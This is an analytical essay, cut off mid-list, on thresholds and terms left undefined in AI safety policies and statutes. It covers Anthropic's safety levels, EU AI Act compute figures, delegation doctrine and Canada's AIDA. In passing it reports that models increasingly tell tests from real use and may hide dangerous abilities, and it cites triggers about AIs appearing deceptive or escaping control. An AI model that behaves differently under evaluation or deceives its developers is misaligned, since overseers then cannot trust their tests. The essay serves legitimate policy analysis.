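# Placeholder thresholds and deferred rule-making in AI safety policies and statutes

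## What AI rules leave to be decided later

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, adopted a safety policy built around a table of numbered AI Safety Levels (Anthropic, 2023). Each row matches dangerous abilities a model might have with the precautions the company would take. In the row for the fourth level, the company wrote only that it would define the abilities, and the tests for early signs of them, before training any third-level model.

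Legislators often pass AI laws, and companies often publish policies on severe risks, before settling some of the terms that determine what anyone must do, usually because they do not yet know enough to settle them. Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels loosely on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for dangerous organisms, but the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, while the higher AI levels concern systems that nobody had built. Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it an "evidence dilemma", because a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

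### Open parameters

An open parameter is a term that a duty depends on but that drafters leave for someone to settle or revise later. It may concern any of five things.

- Whom the rule covers. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act of 2022 put its main duties on "high-impact systems" and left the government to say in later regulations which systems those were.
- What triggers a duty. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, the European Union presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a figure that the Commission (the EU's executive) can change.
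- What the duty requires. The same Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, for which technical standards were to supply the detail. When the European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, it reported that the standards were still missing.
- Who is exempt. In the amending law of 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, the Council of the EU and the European Parliament left the Commission to specify later which products may skip which of the Act's requirements because other EU safety laws already give equivalent protection.
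- When the duty applies. The Omnibus moved the start of the duties for many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Orrick explains in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Some open parameters are blanks, with no value until someone sets one. Anthropic's fourth row and the Canadian class of high-impact systems were both blanks. Nobody can obey or break a duty that depends on a blank until it is filled. Other parameters have a provisional value, which applies until someone changes it. The EU's figure of 10^25 is provisional. The Commission must amend it "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art, but developers whose models exceed the current figure already have to meet the duties attached to it.

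Vague wording is a borderline case. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A court could apply this definition as it stands, so it is not a blank, but it gives little help to an engineer who needs to know before a training run whether the law will cover the resulting model. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission acknowledged that the definition contains no specific criteria a developer could check, and supplied a working test: training compute above 10^23 operations, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text.

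An open parameter may stay open longer than its drafters intended, and a fallback rule determines what applies if it does. The fallback in Anthropic's policy was a pledge to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to comply with the safety procedures for their level. The fallback in the high-risk part of the AI Act was cruder, because the statute fixed 2 August 2026 as the date the duties would begin, with or without standards. EU legislators avoided that only by changing the law. According to the law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they split the AI amendments from a larger package and hurried them through, so that the new dates took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

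The fallback rule strongly affects who gains from delay. If no duty applies until someone fills the blank, the companies that would bear the duty lose nothing while the regulator hesitates. If a company must stop training until it fills the blank itself, it has a strong reason to do so, possibly with a requirement that is easy to meet. A provisional value serves as its own fallback because it stays in place until someone replaces it, even if it is outdated.

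### Who settles the term, and with what force

Drafters can leave details of a rule for different bodies to decide later, and the instruments those bodies use bind different parties.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Regulations or decrees | A minister or the cabinet, under a power in the statute | Everyone to whom the statute applies |
| Agency rule-making | A US agency, normally after publishing a draft and taking comments | Everyone within the agency's legal authority; courts can strike the rule down |
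| EU delegated act | The European Commission, if neither Parliament nor Council objects | Everyone to whom the EU law applies |
| Guidelines | The regulator that enforces the law | No company directly, though they show how the regulator means to enforce |
| Harmonised standards | European standards bodies | Nobody, but a company that follows them enjoys a presumption that it complies |
| Revision of a company policy | The company's board or management | The company, until it revises the policy again |

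The Commission would change the 10^25 compute threshold through a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law. Under *Article 97*, again in the European Commission's edition, the Commission consults experts from each member state, adopts the act, and then simultaneously notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. Either body has three months to object and can extend that period by another three, but neither can amend the text. The act enters into force if neither objects, or earlier if both declare that they will not. Either body can also revoke the Commission's power, though acts already in force remain valid. The power to change the threshold runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension.

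Guidelines are quicker to produce. The Commission consulted the public on its guidelines for general-purpose models from 22 April to 22 May 2025 and published the final text on 18 July. In between, it changed the compute figure it had proposed for recognising such models because it concluded that several small research models in its sample were unrepresentative. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them, so a developer who disregards them is relying on winning in court.

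Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, show that a threshold's effect depends on its legal form. The 10^23 figure in the guidelines is an "indicative criterion", so a model can exceed it and still not count as general-purpose AI. The Commission gives the example of a model that only transcribes speech, even if its developer used 10^24 operations to train it. The 10^25 figure in the Act is a legal presumption. A developer whose model exceeds it must notify the Commission. If the developer thinks the model is harmless, it must prove this, and the legislators expected such arguments to succeed only "exceptionally".

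Technical standards are voluntary in form. Under the AI Act (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*), a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform to the law. A company that takes another route has to show that it conforms, which is why conformity is harder to establish when no standards exist.

Company policies are an even weaker constraint, since the companies that make them can also amend them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These are policies on how a company will test for and handle severe risks from its most capable models. Most such measures remain voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of the practices legal requirements. A clause that a company wrote for itself can then become legally binding, and any blank in it concerns the regulator as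 well as the company.

### Capability thresholds and compute thresholds

Rule-makers would like to regulate dangerous ability. A capability threshold does so directly by requiring further safeguards once a model can do a certain harmful thing to a certain degree. Anthropic's 2023 policy had two such triggers for its third level. The first, stated in words, was that access to the model would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with what search engines and textbooks already allow. The second was a number, an overall success rate of 50% on a list of tasks that a model would need to master to copy itself and survive without human help.

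Both kinds are hard to apply. Somebody has to design the tests, and the company admitted that those for misuse were "fundamentally difficult" and that experts still disagreed about the threats. The full test also requires an existing model, and by then the developer has spent most of the money. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so tests could fail to detect dangerous abilities before release.

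Lawmakers have therefore often based thresholds on compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. A compute threshold applies to the total number of operations over the whole of training, not to the speed of the machine.

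The argument for using training compute as a stand-in for danger relies on scaling laws, the observation that language models perform better when developers train them with more compute. If ability rises with compute and danger rises with ability, a high compute figure is a reason to look closely at a model. Meyers and colleagues criticize the method but acknowledge that developers can measure compute objectively and early, and that outsiders can verify the figure. The European Commission adds that compute combines the size of the model and the quantity of its training data in one number, though it calls that number an "imperfect proxy".

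For a common type of language model, in which every parameter takes part in every calculation, the Commission gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards through the model to correct the parameters takes about four more.

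Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The estimate of 3.6 × 10^25 is more than three times the EU threshold of 10^25 but only a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold that American rule-makers have used, so the same model is covered by one and not the other. A developer training on 15 trillion tokens would cross the EU threshold at about 110 billion parameters and the American one at about 1.1 trillion. The formula is rough, but the Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%, and an error of that size in either direction would not move this estimate across either threshold.

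A developer can also calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. In one of the Commission's examples, 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s at half of peak speed is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, the 400-billion-parameter model would need about 20 million chip-hours.

The Commission's other examples show that training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. A model with 600 million parameters exceeded the threshold, at 1.3 × 10^23, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

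The stand-in fails in both directions, since some models above a line will be harmless and some below it will not. The second error worries Meyers and colleagues in the case of distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to teach a smaller one. The small model may inherit much of the large one's ability, and the risks with it, yet under the Commission's guidelines its developer need not count the compute that went into the teacher. (Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported the CERRE project, and both have an interest in the answer, but the point about distillation holds regardless.)

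Better methods have the same effect. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and some of them advanced the frontier of AI capability. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded that a 10^26 threshold would, on its own, miss capable models. The company has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The drawback of a lower threshold is that any fixed threshold covers more models every year as compute gets cheaper. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028.

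*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses another possible stand-in, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. It reflects improvements in method that a count of operations misses, but not the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that each company adopt limits based partly on loss and not cross them until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached given milestones, which someone would have to define.

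The deadline for settling an open parameter may be a date, which a regulator can miss. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due in February 2026, but Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that a draft appeared on 19 May. The deadline may also be an event, such as the training of a third-level model, which moves closer as the technology advances. Or it may be only "when necessary", which lets the body that has to act decide whether the time has come. To judge a case, a reader needs to know which term was open, who had to settle it and by when, what applied in the meantime, and what happened.

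## The arguments for and against deciding later

Legislators left terms open long before anyone regulated AI, so most of the arguments on both sides were made about older subjects, such as speed limits, border patrols and telephone charges.

### Why drafters leave terms open

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares rules, whose content is settled before people act, with standards, whose content is settled afterwards. A speed limit is a rule. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides only after the event whether the driver went too fast. Rules are harder to write, since somebody has to work out the right answer in advance, but standards are harder to use, since every driver has to guess what a court would think and every court has to work out the answer again.

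The number of cases therefore matters a great deal. Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator would spend 100 to find the right threshold, and each company would spend 5 to work out its duties without one. Writing the rule lowers total spending once more than 20 companies need the answer. The count is still small at the frontier of AI, where only 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. A regulator overseeing so few firms, with such unusual systems, has some justification for telling them to take reasonable precautions and judging each case as it comes. That justification weakens if more than a hundred models exceed the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028, as Kumar and Manning forecast.

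An open parameter does not fit neatly into this scheme. If the decider sets it before companies act, it becomes a rule completed late. If companies have to act first, they may be worse off than under a standard, because a court can always decide what "reasonable" means but may have no authority to supply a list that a minister never wrote.

The second argument for waiting is that a lawmaker who picks a threshold today cannot use what evaluators will learn over the next two years. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open "option value". It is large when useful information is coming, an early choice would be hard to undo, and little harm happens in the meantime. People who disagree about deferral in AI policy often disagree about whether the last condition holds.

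They may also disagree about where the information comes from. Some of it arrives only if somebody tries out a rule. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues for releasing early and iterating, as software companies do. He thinks this may be the best hope of reducing risk at a satisfactory pace. His argument favours a provisional value over a blank, because nobody learns much from operating a rule with no content.

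A third defence comes from the economics of contracts. Two firms that sign a ten-year supply agreement cannot list everything that might happen, so they leave gaps and agree on who decides when something unforeseen comes up. Economists call such contracts incomplete. On this view, gaps are unavoidable, and a drafter who tries to close them all will produce a long list that still misses the case that matters. But whoever has the right to fill the gaps tends to use it in their own interest, and the other side, expecting this, invests less in the relationship. The main design decision is therefore who fills the gaps, and in a company's own safety policy, the company does.

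Another argument for leaving details to an agency is that it can hire people who know how to count training compute or test a model for dangerous abilities, and it can look at confidential results. Even severe critics of delegation accept part of this argument. In *Democracy Denied?* (2021), the House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee endorsed its predecessor's 1993 view that Parliament could not scrutinise the mass of technical detail if all of it were in Acts, and that passing a new Act for every small change would place "impossible burdens" on Parliament.

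### An example with numbers

To see when waiting is better, suppose a lawmaker needs a threshold and has a 50% chance of choosing the wrong one. They can fix a value permanently, leave a blank, or set a provisional value. Let q be the chance that whoever is responsible fills in the blank or revises the provisional value on time.

- A fixed value costs 10 if it is wrong, so its expected cost is 0.5 × 10 = 5.
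- A blank costs 1 if the decider fills it on time, because there is no rule for a while, and 12 if nobody ever fills it. Its expected cost is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 12 = 12 − 11q.
- A provisional value, if wrong, costs 4 before revision and 6 more if the revision never comes. Its expected cost is 0.5 × [4 + 6 × (1 − q)] = 5 − 3q.

| Chance of timely action (q) | Fixed value | Blank | Provisional value |
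|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3.75 | 2.75 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

Leaving a blank is better than setting a fixed value only if q exceeds 7/11, or about 0.64, and better than setting a provisional value only if q exceeds 0.875. So a lawmaker needs a fairly reliable decider to justify leaving a blank instead of fixing a guess, and a very reliable one if the guess could be corrected later.

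These results depend heavily on the 12, the loss assigned to a duty that never takes effect. A good fallback rule can reduce that loss and make up for a slow regulator. Suppose a protective rule applies whenever the decider misses the deadline, and that it halves the loss to 6. The blank then has an expected loss of 6 − 5q, which is lower than the fixed value's once q exceeds 0.2 and lower than the provisional value's once q exceeds 0.5.

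The example overstates the benefit of revision because it assumes that the decider changes only wrong values and always replaces them with right ones. In practice, someone may weaken a right value. If that happens with probability w whenever the original value was right, and again costs 10, the expected cost of the provisional value rises to 5 − 3q + 5w. The provisional value then has a lower expected cost than the fixed value only if w is below 0.6q. At q = 0.5, a 30% chance of harmful weakening cancels the advantage.

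The example also leaves out who gains and who loses from deferral. The public may bear most of the harm from a missing threshold while companies save money on compliance. The example also treats q as fixed, although people with a stake in the outcome help determine its value. Much of the case against deferral is that q is lower and w higher than drafters suppose.

### Why the later decision may go wrong

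A company with no dangerous model loses almost nothing by promising to pause if it ever builds one, and it gains some trust from regulators and its own staff. If two years later it has built the model and rivals have something similar, a pause would cost it a great deal of revenue. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that a plan that looked best to someone in advance no longer looks best to the same person when the time comes to carry it out.

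Leaving a threshold undefined also lets a company quietly avoid an obligation without breaking its word, because it can later set the threshold just above its new model's capabilities. Anthropic's promise to define its fourth safety level later carried this risk. Governments have the same problem when a duty they announced to general approval is about to take effect and businesses complain about the cost.

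Defenders of deferral can reply that the usual remedy for time inconsistency is to give the later decision to someone who gains nothing from breaking the promise. This is one reason governments gave independent central banks control of interest rates. Leaving a threshold to an outside body can likewise protect a commitment that the party making it would be tempted to abandon. The objection is therefore strongest when that party also sets the threshold.

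Another worry about deciding later is lobbying. A bill attracts reporters and opposition politicians, but a consultation on a technical definition attracts mainly the firms that the definition will bind, because they have the most at stake and the staff to read the draft. The European Commission's consultation on its guidelines for general-purpose models lasted one month, which is enough time for a company with a policy department to respond but rather short for anyone else.

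But companies lobby legislators as well, and a legislator can vote for a weak threshold without giving a reason. A US agency normally takes public comments before setting a threshold, and it can lose in court if its reasoning is inadequate. This argument is fairly good for agency rules, is weaker for guidelines, and doesn't apply to a policy that a company revises in private.

Open terms also make planning harder for the companies they are supposed to govern. A developer plans its data centres and training runs well ahead, and if it cannot tell whether a law will cover its next model, it may overspend on precautions or delay them. Small firms often can't afford the lawyers that large firms can hire to assess whether a law is likely to apply.

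A provisional value removes most of this difficulty, since a company can comply with the figure that applies today. Even fixing everything in the statute gives limited certainty, because legislators can change their minds, as EU legislators did about the starting date for duties on high-risk AI systems.

### Skeleton bills

The House of Lords committee had a more basic complaint about bills that leave out the policy itself, which it calls skeleton bills. In an earlier report it described them as "little more than a licence to legislate". In the Haulage Permits and Trailer Registration Bill, for example, 16 of the 24 clauses contained delegated powers, and each of the first five began "Regulations may". The committee denounced only four bills as skeletal in roughly its first five years, but by 2021 it thought the number had grown markedly, partly because of Brexit.

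Members of Parliament cannot tell what such a bill will do, and they have little chance to change it afterwards. Ministers usually fill in the details through statutory instruments, which, with a handful of exceptions, neither House can amend. Each House can only accept or reject an instrument as a whole, and it seldom rejects one. Between 1968 and 2021 the Lords defeated the government over five instruments. Peers can also pass a motion of regret, as they did by 221 votes to 211 over one set of coronavirus regulations, but such a motion does not stop the regulations from applying.

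The committee also worried about what it called disguised legislation, in which ministers in effect make law through guidance, protocols or determinations that Parliament may never see. It was wary of "Henry VIII powers", which let a minister amend an Act of Parliament by regulation. The European Commission's power to change the compute figure in the AI Act is similar, though much narrower than many of the British examples.

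Ministers and officials defended skeleton bills on practical grounds. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, told the committee that a newly elected government is in a hurry to carry out its promises, and that broad powers are sometimes the only way to achieve the objective. Elizabeth Gardiner, who headed the office that drafts government bills, agreed that this was true of a bill to devolve powers to English cities, because the text could not include all the details.

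In her other example, by contrast, a skeleton bill saved no time. The government introduced a childcare bill in 2015 with most of the policy missing, and according to Gardiner the bill then made no progress for months, until officials had worked out the missing policy and added it to the text. The committee said that the principal aspects of a policy belong in the bill and that a minister can settle the detailed implementation later. It wanted any department that introduces a skeleton bill to declare that it is one, justify the choice and explain what limits the powers.

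The line between policy and implementation is useful for AI, although it is not sharp. Setting a compute figure for a class of models that the law already describes looks like implementation, while deciding which AI systems the law covers at all looks like policy. Canada's proposed Act left that second decision to regulations.

### What courts allow

EU law makes a similar distinction in Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Legislators may let the Commission supplement or amend only the "non-essential elements" of a law. They must decide the essential elements themselves and define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the Commission's power in the law. The treaty doesn't list which elements are essential, so the Court of Justice looks for political choices that require weighing conflicting interests. In 2012 it annulled a Council decision on sea-border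 patrols that gave border guards powers such as seizing vessels. The Court held that these powers could interfere with fundamental rights so much that only the legislature could grant them.

A lawyer could argue either way about whether setting a compute threshold is a political matter. The threshold determines which developers have heavier duties, but the EU's figure is only a way of recognising models with "high impact capabilities", a category the legislators created themselves.

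The US Constitution gives all legislative power to Congress, which in theory cannot pass it on. In practice, the Supreme Court lets Congress give agencies discretion if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The Harvard Law Review called this doctrine "remarkably lax" in its comment on the latest major case, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Court has struck down statutes under the doctrine only twice, both times in 1935.

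The case concerned an open parameter that closely resembles a threshold. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telephone carriers pay a percentage of their revenue towards services for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress set no rate or cap. It told the agency to collect "sufficient" money and described the service as an "evolving level" that the agency would update as technology advanced. The rate for the first quarter of 2022 was 25.2%. The non-profit Consumers' Research, with a carrier and several consumers, argued that Congress had to set a numerical limit.

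In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for them that "sufficient" sets a ceiling as well as a floor, because the agency may not collect more than the programmes need. She also pointed out that a number can constrain less than words, since a law that let the agency charge up to $5 trillion would have passed the challengers' test.

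Congress could let an agency set an AI threshold, and even tell it to keep changing the threshold, if Congress made the general policy and the limits of the agency's power clear. The Supreme Court asks for more guidance when a decision will affect the whole national economy than when it settles a narrow technical term. An AI threshold might fit either description, so a careful drafter would assume that the Court will want more guidance.

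The same ruling also bears on who may set a threshold. A private company prepares the estimates behind the FCC's rate, and the justices accepted this because the agency can revise the estimates and makes the final decision. In an older case about the coal industry, the Court struck down a law that let some producers set rules for the rest. By that reasoning, Congress could ask leading AI developers to recommend a threshold, but a law that let them impose one on their competitors would be legally vulnerable.

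Vague wording in a statute is riskier than it used to be. For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, US courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what an unclear term means, although they may consider the agency's experience. Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term. One of the Court's examples is a law that requires nuclear companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations" of the nuclear regulator. Such express grants never depended on *Chevron*, according to *After Chevron* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024).

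If a law covers "frontier models" without saying what they are or who defines them, a court will ultimately decide what the term means. If the law leaves the definition to an agency's regulations, the court checks only that the agency stayed within its powers and reasoned properly.

A commentator on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, thinks the Court has lost interest in reviving stricter limits on delegation because it has found other tools, namely the end of *Chevron* and the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. An agency that tried to regulate AI under an old, general statute would probably have more trouble with these tools than with the intelligible-principle test.

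### If-then commitments

Companies face no such limits when they leave blanks in their own policies. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) is the fullest defence of adopting such policies early. In 2023 he worked with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, on early ideas for company safety policies. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not ready. Karnofsky calls X a tripwire capability.

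The commitment appeals partly because people can agree on it without agreeing about when dangerous models will arrive. Those who expect them soon will expect the commitment to produce serious protections soon, while those who think they are decades away will expect it to require little beyond some testing. The commitment also gives a company a reason to plan, because the company has to estimate when dangerous models will arrive and have the protections ready by then.

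In Karnofsky's main example, X is the ability to advise a malicious person closely enough that they would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological or similar weapon. Y requires that determined users reliably fail to get such advice and that terrorists be highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights (the numbers that make it work). Most of the details are in footnotes and are plainly provisional. The malicious person has a college education, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. A "substantial chance" might be more than 10%. The threshold for catastrophic damage is still open, with the cost of Covid-19 as one reference point.

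Testing for X is harder than describing it. The ideal experiment would be to give the model to novices and count how many built the weapon, but nobody can responsibly run it. Developers therefore use easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the tripwire, but a good score does not prove that the model has crossed it. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by applying the protections once the tests show that the capability is near. The tests work well for weak models but become less informative as models improve, because passing every easy test is little evidence in either direction.

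Karnofsky writes that work on such commitments should count as "experimenting and prototyping", and that many of the tests might look ill-conceived after another year or two. He argues for publishing them anyway because trying them out shows what is practical and gives regulators a starting point. He imagined that regulation based on tested commitments might be possible after about two years, which would be about now. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) later proposed six candidate tripwire capabilities.

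I think this is a good argument for setting provisional values but not for leaving blanks, because no one can test a value that hasn't been set.

In his Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky writes that one should not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he wants regulation stricter than companies would choose. In the meantime, he would allow an explicit escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a rival without such commitments is close to building a more capable model. This deals with part of the time-inconsistency problem, because outsiders can at least see in advance when the promise lapses. But it also makes the promise weakest when competition is most intense, which may be when people need it most.

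*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a sharper criticism. It lists triggers that someone might have written in 2020, such as an AI that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' aims. It argues that models have now met or nearly met all of them, so companies should pause until they know what protections are appropriate. This argument relies partly on hindsight, because nobody had committed to those triggers and anyone who picks them today already knows which ones models have met. A harmless laboratory demonstration would also meet a broad trigger. Still, people get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them, and writing down a threshold early makes it harder to forget what they used to think.

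### The marks of a sound deferral

The arguments above suggest five things to look for in an open parameter. An outsider can check each from published documents, without guessing at anyone's motives.

- A named decider. The text should identify who settles the term, preferably someone who does not profit from leaving it open.
- A deadline. Outsiders must be able to tell when it has passed, so "when necessary" fails the test.
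- Criteria for the decision. They should be definite enough for a critic to show that the decider got it wrong.
- A fallback rule that protects. The text should settle what applies on the day after a missed deadline, and the people whom the rule is supposed to protect should not be the ones who lose by the delay.
- Public notice of changes. The decider should publish the old value, the new one and the reasons, preferably before the change takes effect.

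Naming who will decide later is not enough. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024) leaves the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States, China and other countries to decide when AI comes too close to escaping human control. A reader on the forum where the proposal appeared objected that this was hardly a solution if the institutes would work out the crucial details later.

The American telephone charge does much better. The FCC sets it every quarter and must raise enough money for programmes that Congress described. The agency publishes each proposed rate and takes comments. If it does nothing for 14 days, the proposed rate takes effect, so the subsidies continue. Consumers' Research used the comment period to ask for a rate of 0%, and the agency let the proposed 25.2% take effect without replying. An open parameter can have all five marks and still produce a rate that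 many of the people paying it dislike.

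## Canada and South Korea: laws that left their scope to later regulations

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. South Korea's legislature passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024. Both texts left the executive to decide later which AI systems would bear some of the main duties. The Korean government did so by the time its law took effect on 22 January 2026. Canada's Parliament never passed Bill C-27, so the Canadian government never made that decision.

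### What AIDA left open

Under AIDA, a company responsible for a high-impact system had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, check that its measures worked, publish a plain-language description of the system, and tell the minister if the system caused or was likely to cause "material harm". The bill defined a high-impact system as one that "meets the criteria for a high-impact system that are established in regulations", but no such regulations existed. An MP read the clause aloud in the House of Commons, called it a tautology, and asked, "When will we know what the bill means?" (openparliament.ca).

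The Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* shows how much else the drafters left to regulations:

- what counts as material harm
- which records companies must keep, and what qualifications an auditor needs
- which government bodies, besides the defence and intelligence agencies, could take the products they control outside the Act
- the whole scheme of administrative penalties, including the amounts.

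The cabinet would also choose the day on which each provision took effect, and the bill set no latest date.

Some parts of the bill were complete. A company that broke its duties would have faced a fine of up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. The bill also created a few general crimes that prosecutors could have charged without a definition of "high-impact", such as knowingly or recklessly releasing a system that was likely to cause serious harm and then did. But the preventive duties, which were the main point of the law, would not have applied to any system until the cabinet issued regulations. In the meantime, Canada relied on its existing laws on privacy, consumer products and discrimination. In September 2023 the government added a voluntary code for developers of generative AI, meant to cover the gap until AIDA took effect.

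### The government's defence

In March 2023 the Government of Canada published an explanation of the bill, the *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*. The government argued that regulations could identify the systems more precisely than a statute, stay compatible with foreign rules such as the EU's, and change as the technology advanced. It also listed factors that the cabinet would weigh, including the severity of possible harm, the scale of use, whether people could realistically opt out, and whether another law already dealt with the risk.

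The document also listed systems that interested the government: software that screens people for jobs or credit, biometric identification, content recommendation, and systems critical to health and safety, such as self-driving cars and hospital triage. Within nine months of introducing the bill, then, the government had a fairly good idea of what it wanted to regulate, which makes it harder to argue that it left the scope to later regulations out of ignorance. A better defence is that it wanted to consult before committing itself, though it could have put a first list in the bill and consulted on that.

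The timetable for the first regulations had four steps:

| Step after the bill became law | Months |
|---|---|
| Consultation on what the regulations should contain | 6 |
| Drafting | 12 |
| Consultation on the draft | 3 |
| Period before the regulations took effect | 3 |
| Total | 24 |

On this basis, the government expected AIDA to take effect no sooner than 2025. But the two years would start only when the bill became law, so any delay in Parliament would push the date back. If Parliament had passed the bill in December 2024, companies would have had their first binding definition of a high-impact system in about December 2026. Even then, the government planned to spend the first years on education and voluntary compliance, and the administrative penalties would need separate regulations.

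### Objections from lawyers and civil society

The technology lawyer Barry Sookman wrote in *AIDA companion document overview and questions* (2023) that MPs and the public feared the bill was "nothing but a shell", and that the government had responded with a marketing document. In November he told the Commons industry committee that people knew how large the fines could be but not what a company would have to do to incur one. He called AIDA "unintelligible" and an affront to parliamentary sovereignty (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 099*, 2023). A House of Lords committee had made the same complaint about British skeleton bills.

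Other witnesses agreed that the bill left its central term undefined but disagreed about how to fix this. François Joli-Cœur, who led the AI group at a large law firm, liked the bill's flexibility but thought it wrong to define "high-impact" wholly in regulations, because most of the duties depended on it. He wanted the Act to refer to the risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, perhaps with a list of uses. Another lawyer, Scott Lamb, told the same hearing that the concept needed extensive consultation and review by Parliament (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 096*, 2023).

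Kristen Thomasen, a law professor who spoke for the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund, proposed almost the opposite. She called "high-impact system" the keystone of the law and noted that it was undefined, but she recommended deleting the term. Regulations could then treat different systems differently, without first requiring them to meet a single high threshold. Her proposal would have given the cabinet more discretion than the original bill did. Lamb wanted Parliament to decide more, while Thomasen mainly wanted the law to cover more systems, so no single amendment could have satisfied both.

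Witnesses also distrusted the department that would write the regulations. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) promotes the AI industry, and under the bill it would also enforce the rules it wrote. Alexander Jarvie, a third lawyer at the November hearing, argued that an independent commissioner was necessary because the bill left so much to regulation.

The government's consultations so far were another reason for distrust. The Hill Times' *AI bill ‘democratically illegitimate’ and litigation ‘likely’ without proper consultations* reports on a submission to the committee in which Andrew Clement of the University of Toronto analysed 314 consultations that the minister had listed. Businesses accounted for 216, academics for 28 and civil society groups for nine. The phrase "democratically illegitimate" came from the Assembly of First Nations and civil society organisations.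 The count doesn't show what anyone said or how much it mattered. Still, the government was asking these groups to accept a missing definition in return for a promise of later consultation, which they had little reason to trust.

### The amendments of November 2023

The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023), François-Philippe Champagne, sent the committee the text of his amendments on 28 November, the day Sookman and Thomasen testified. He wrote that the most consistent request had been for more clarity. A system would now count as high-impact if at least one of its intended uses could reasonably fall within a class on a list attached to the Act. There were seven classes:

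1. decisions about employment, such as hiring, pay and dismissal
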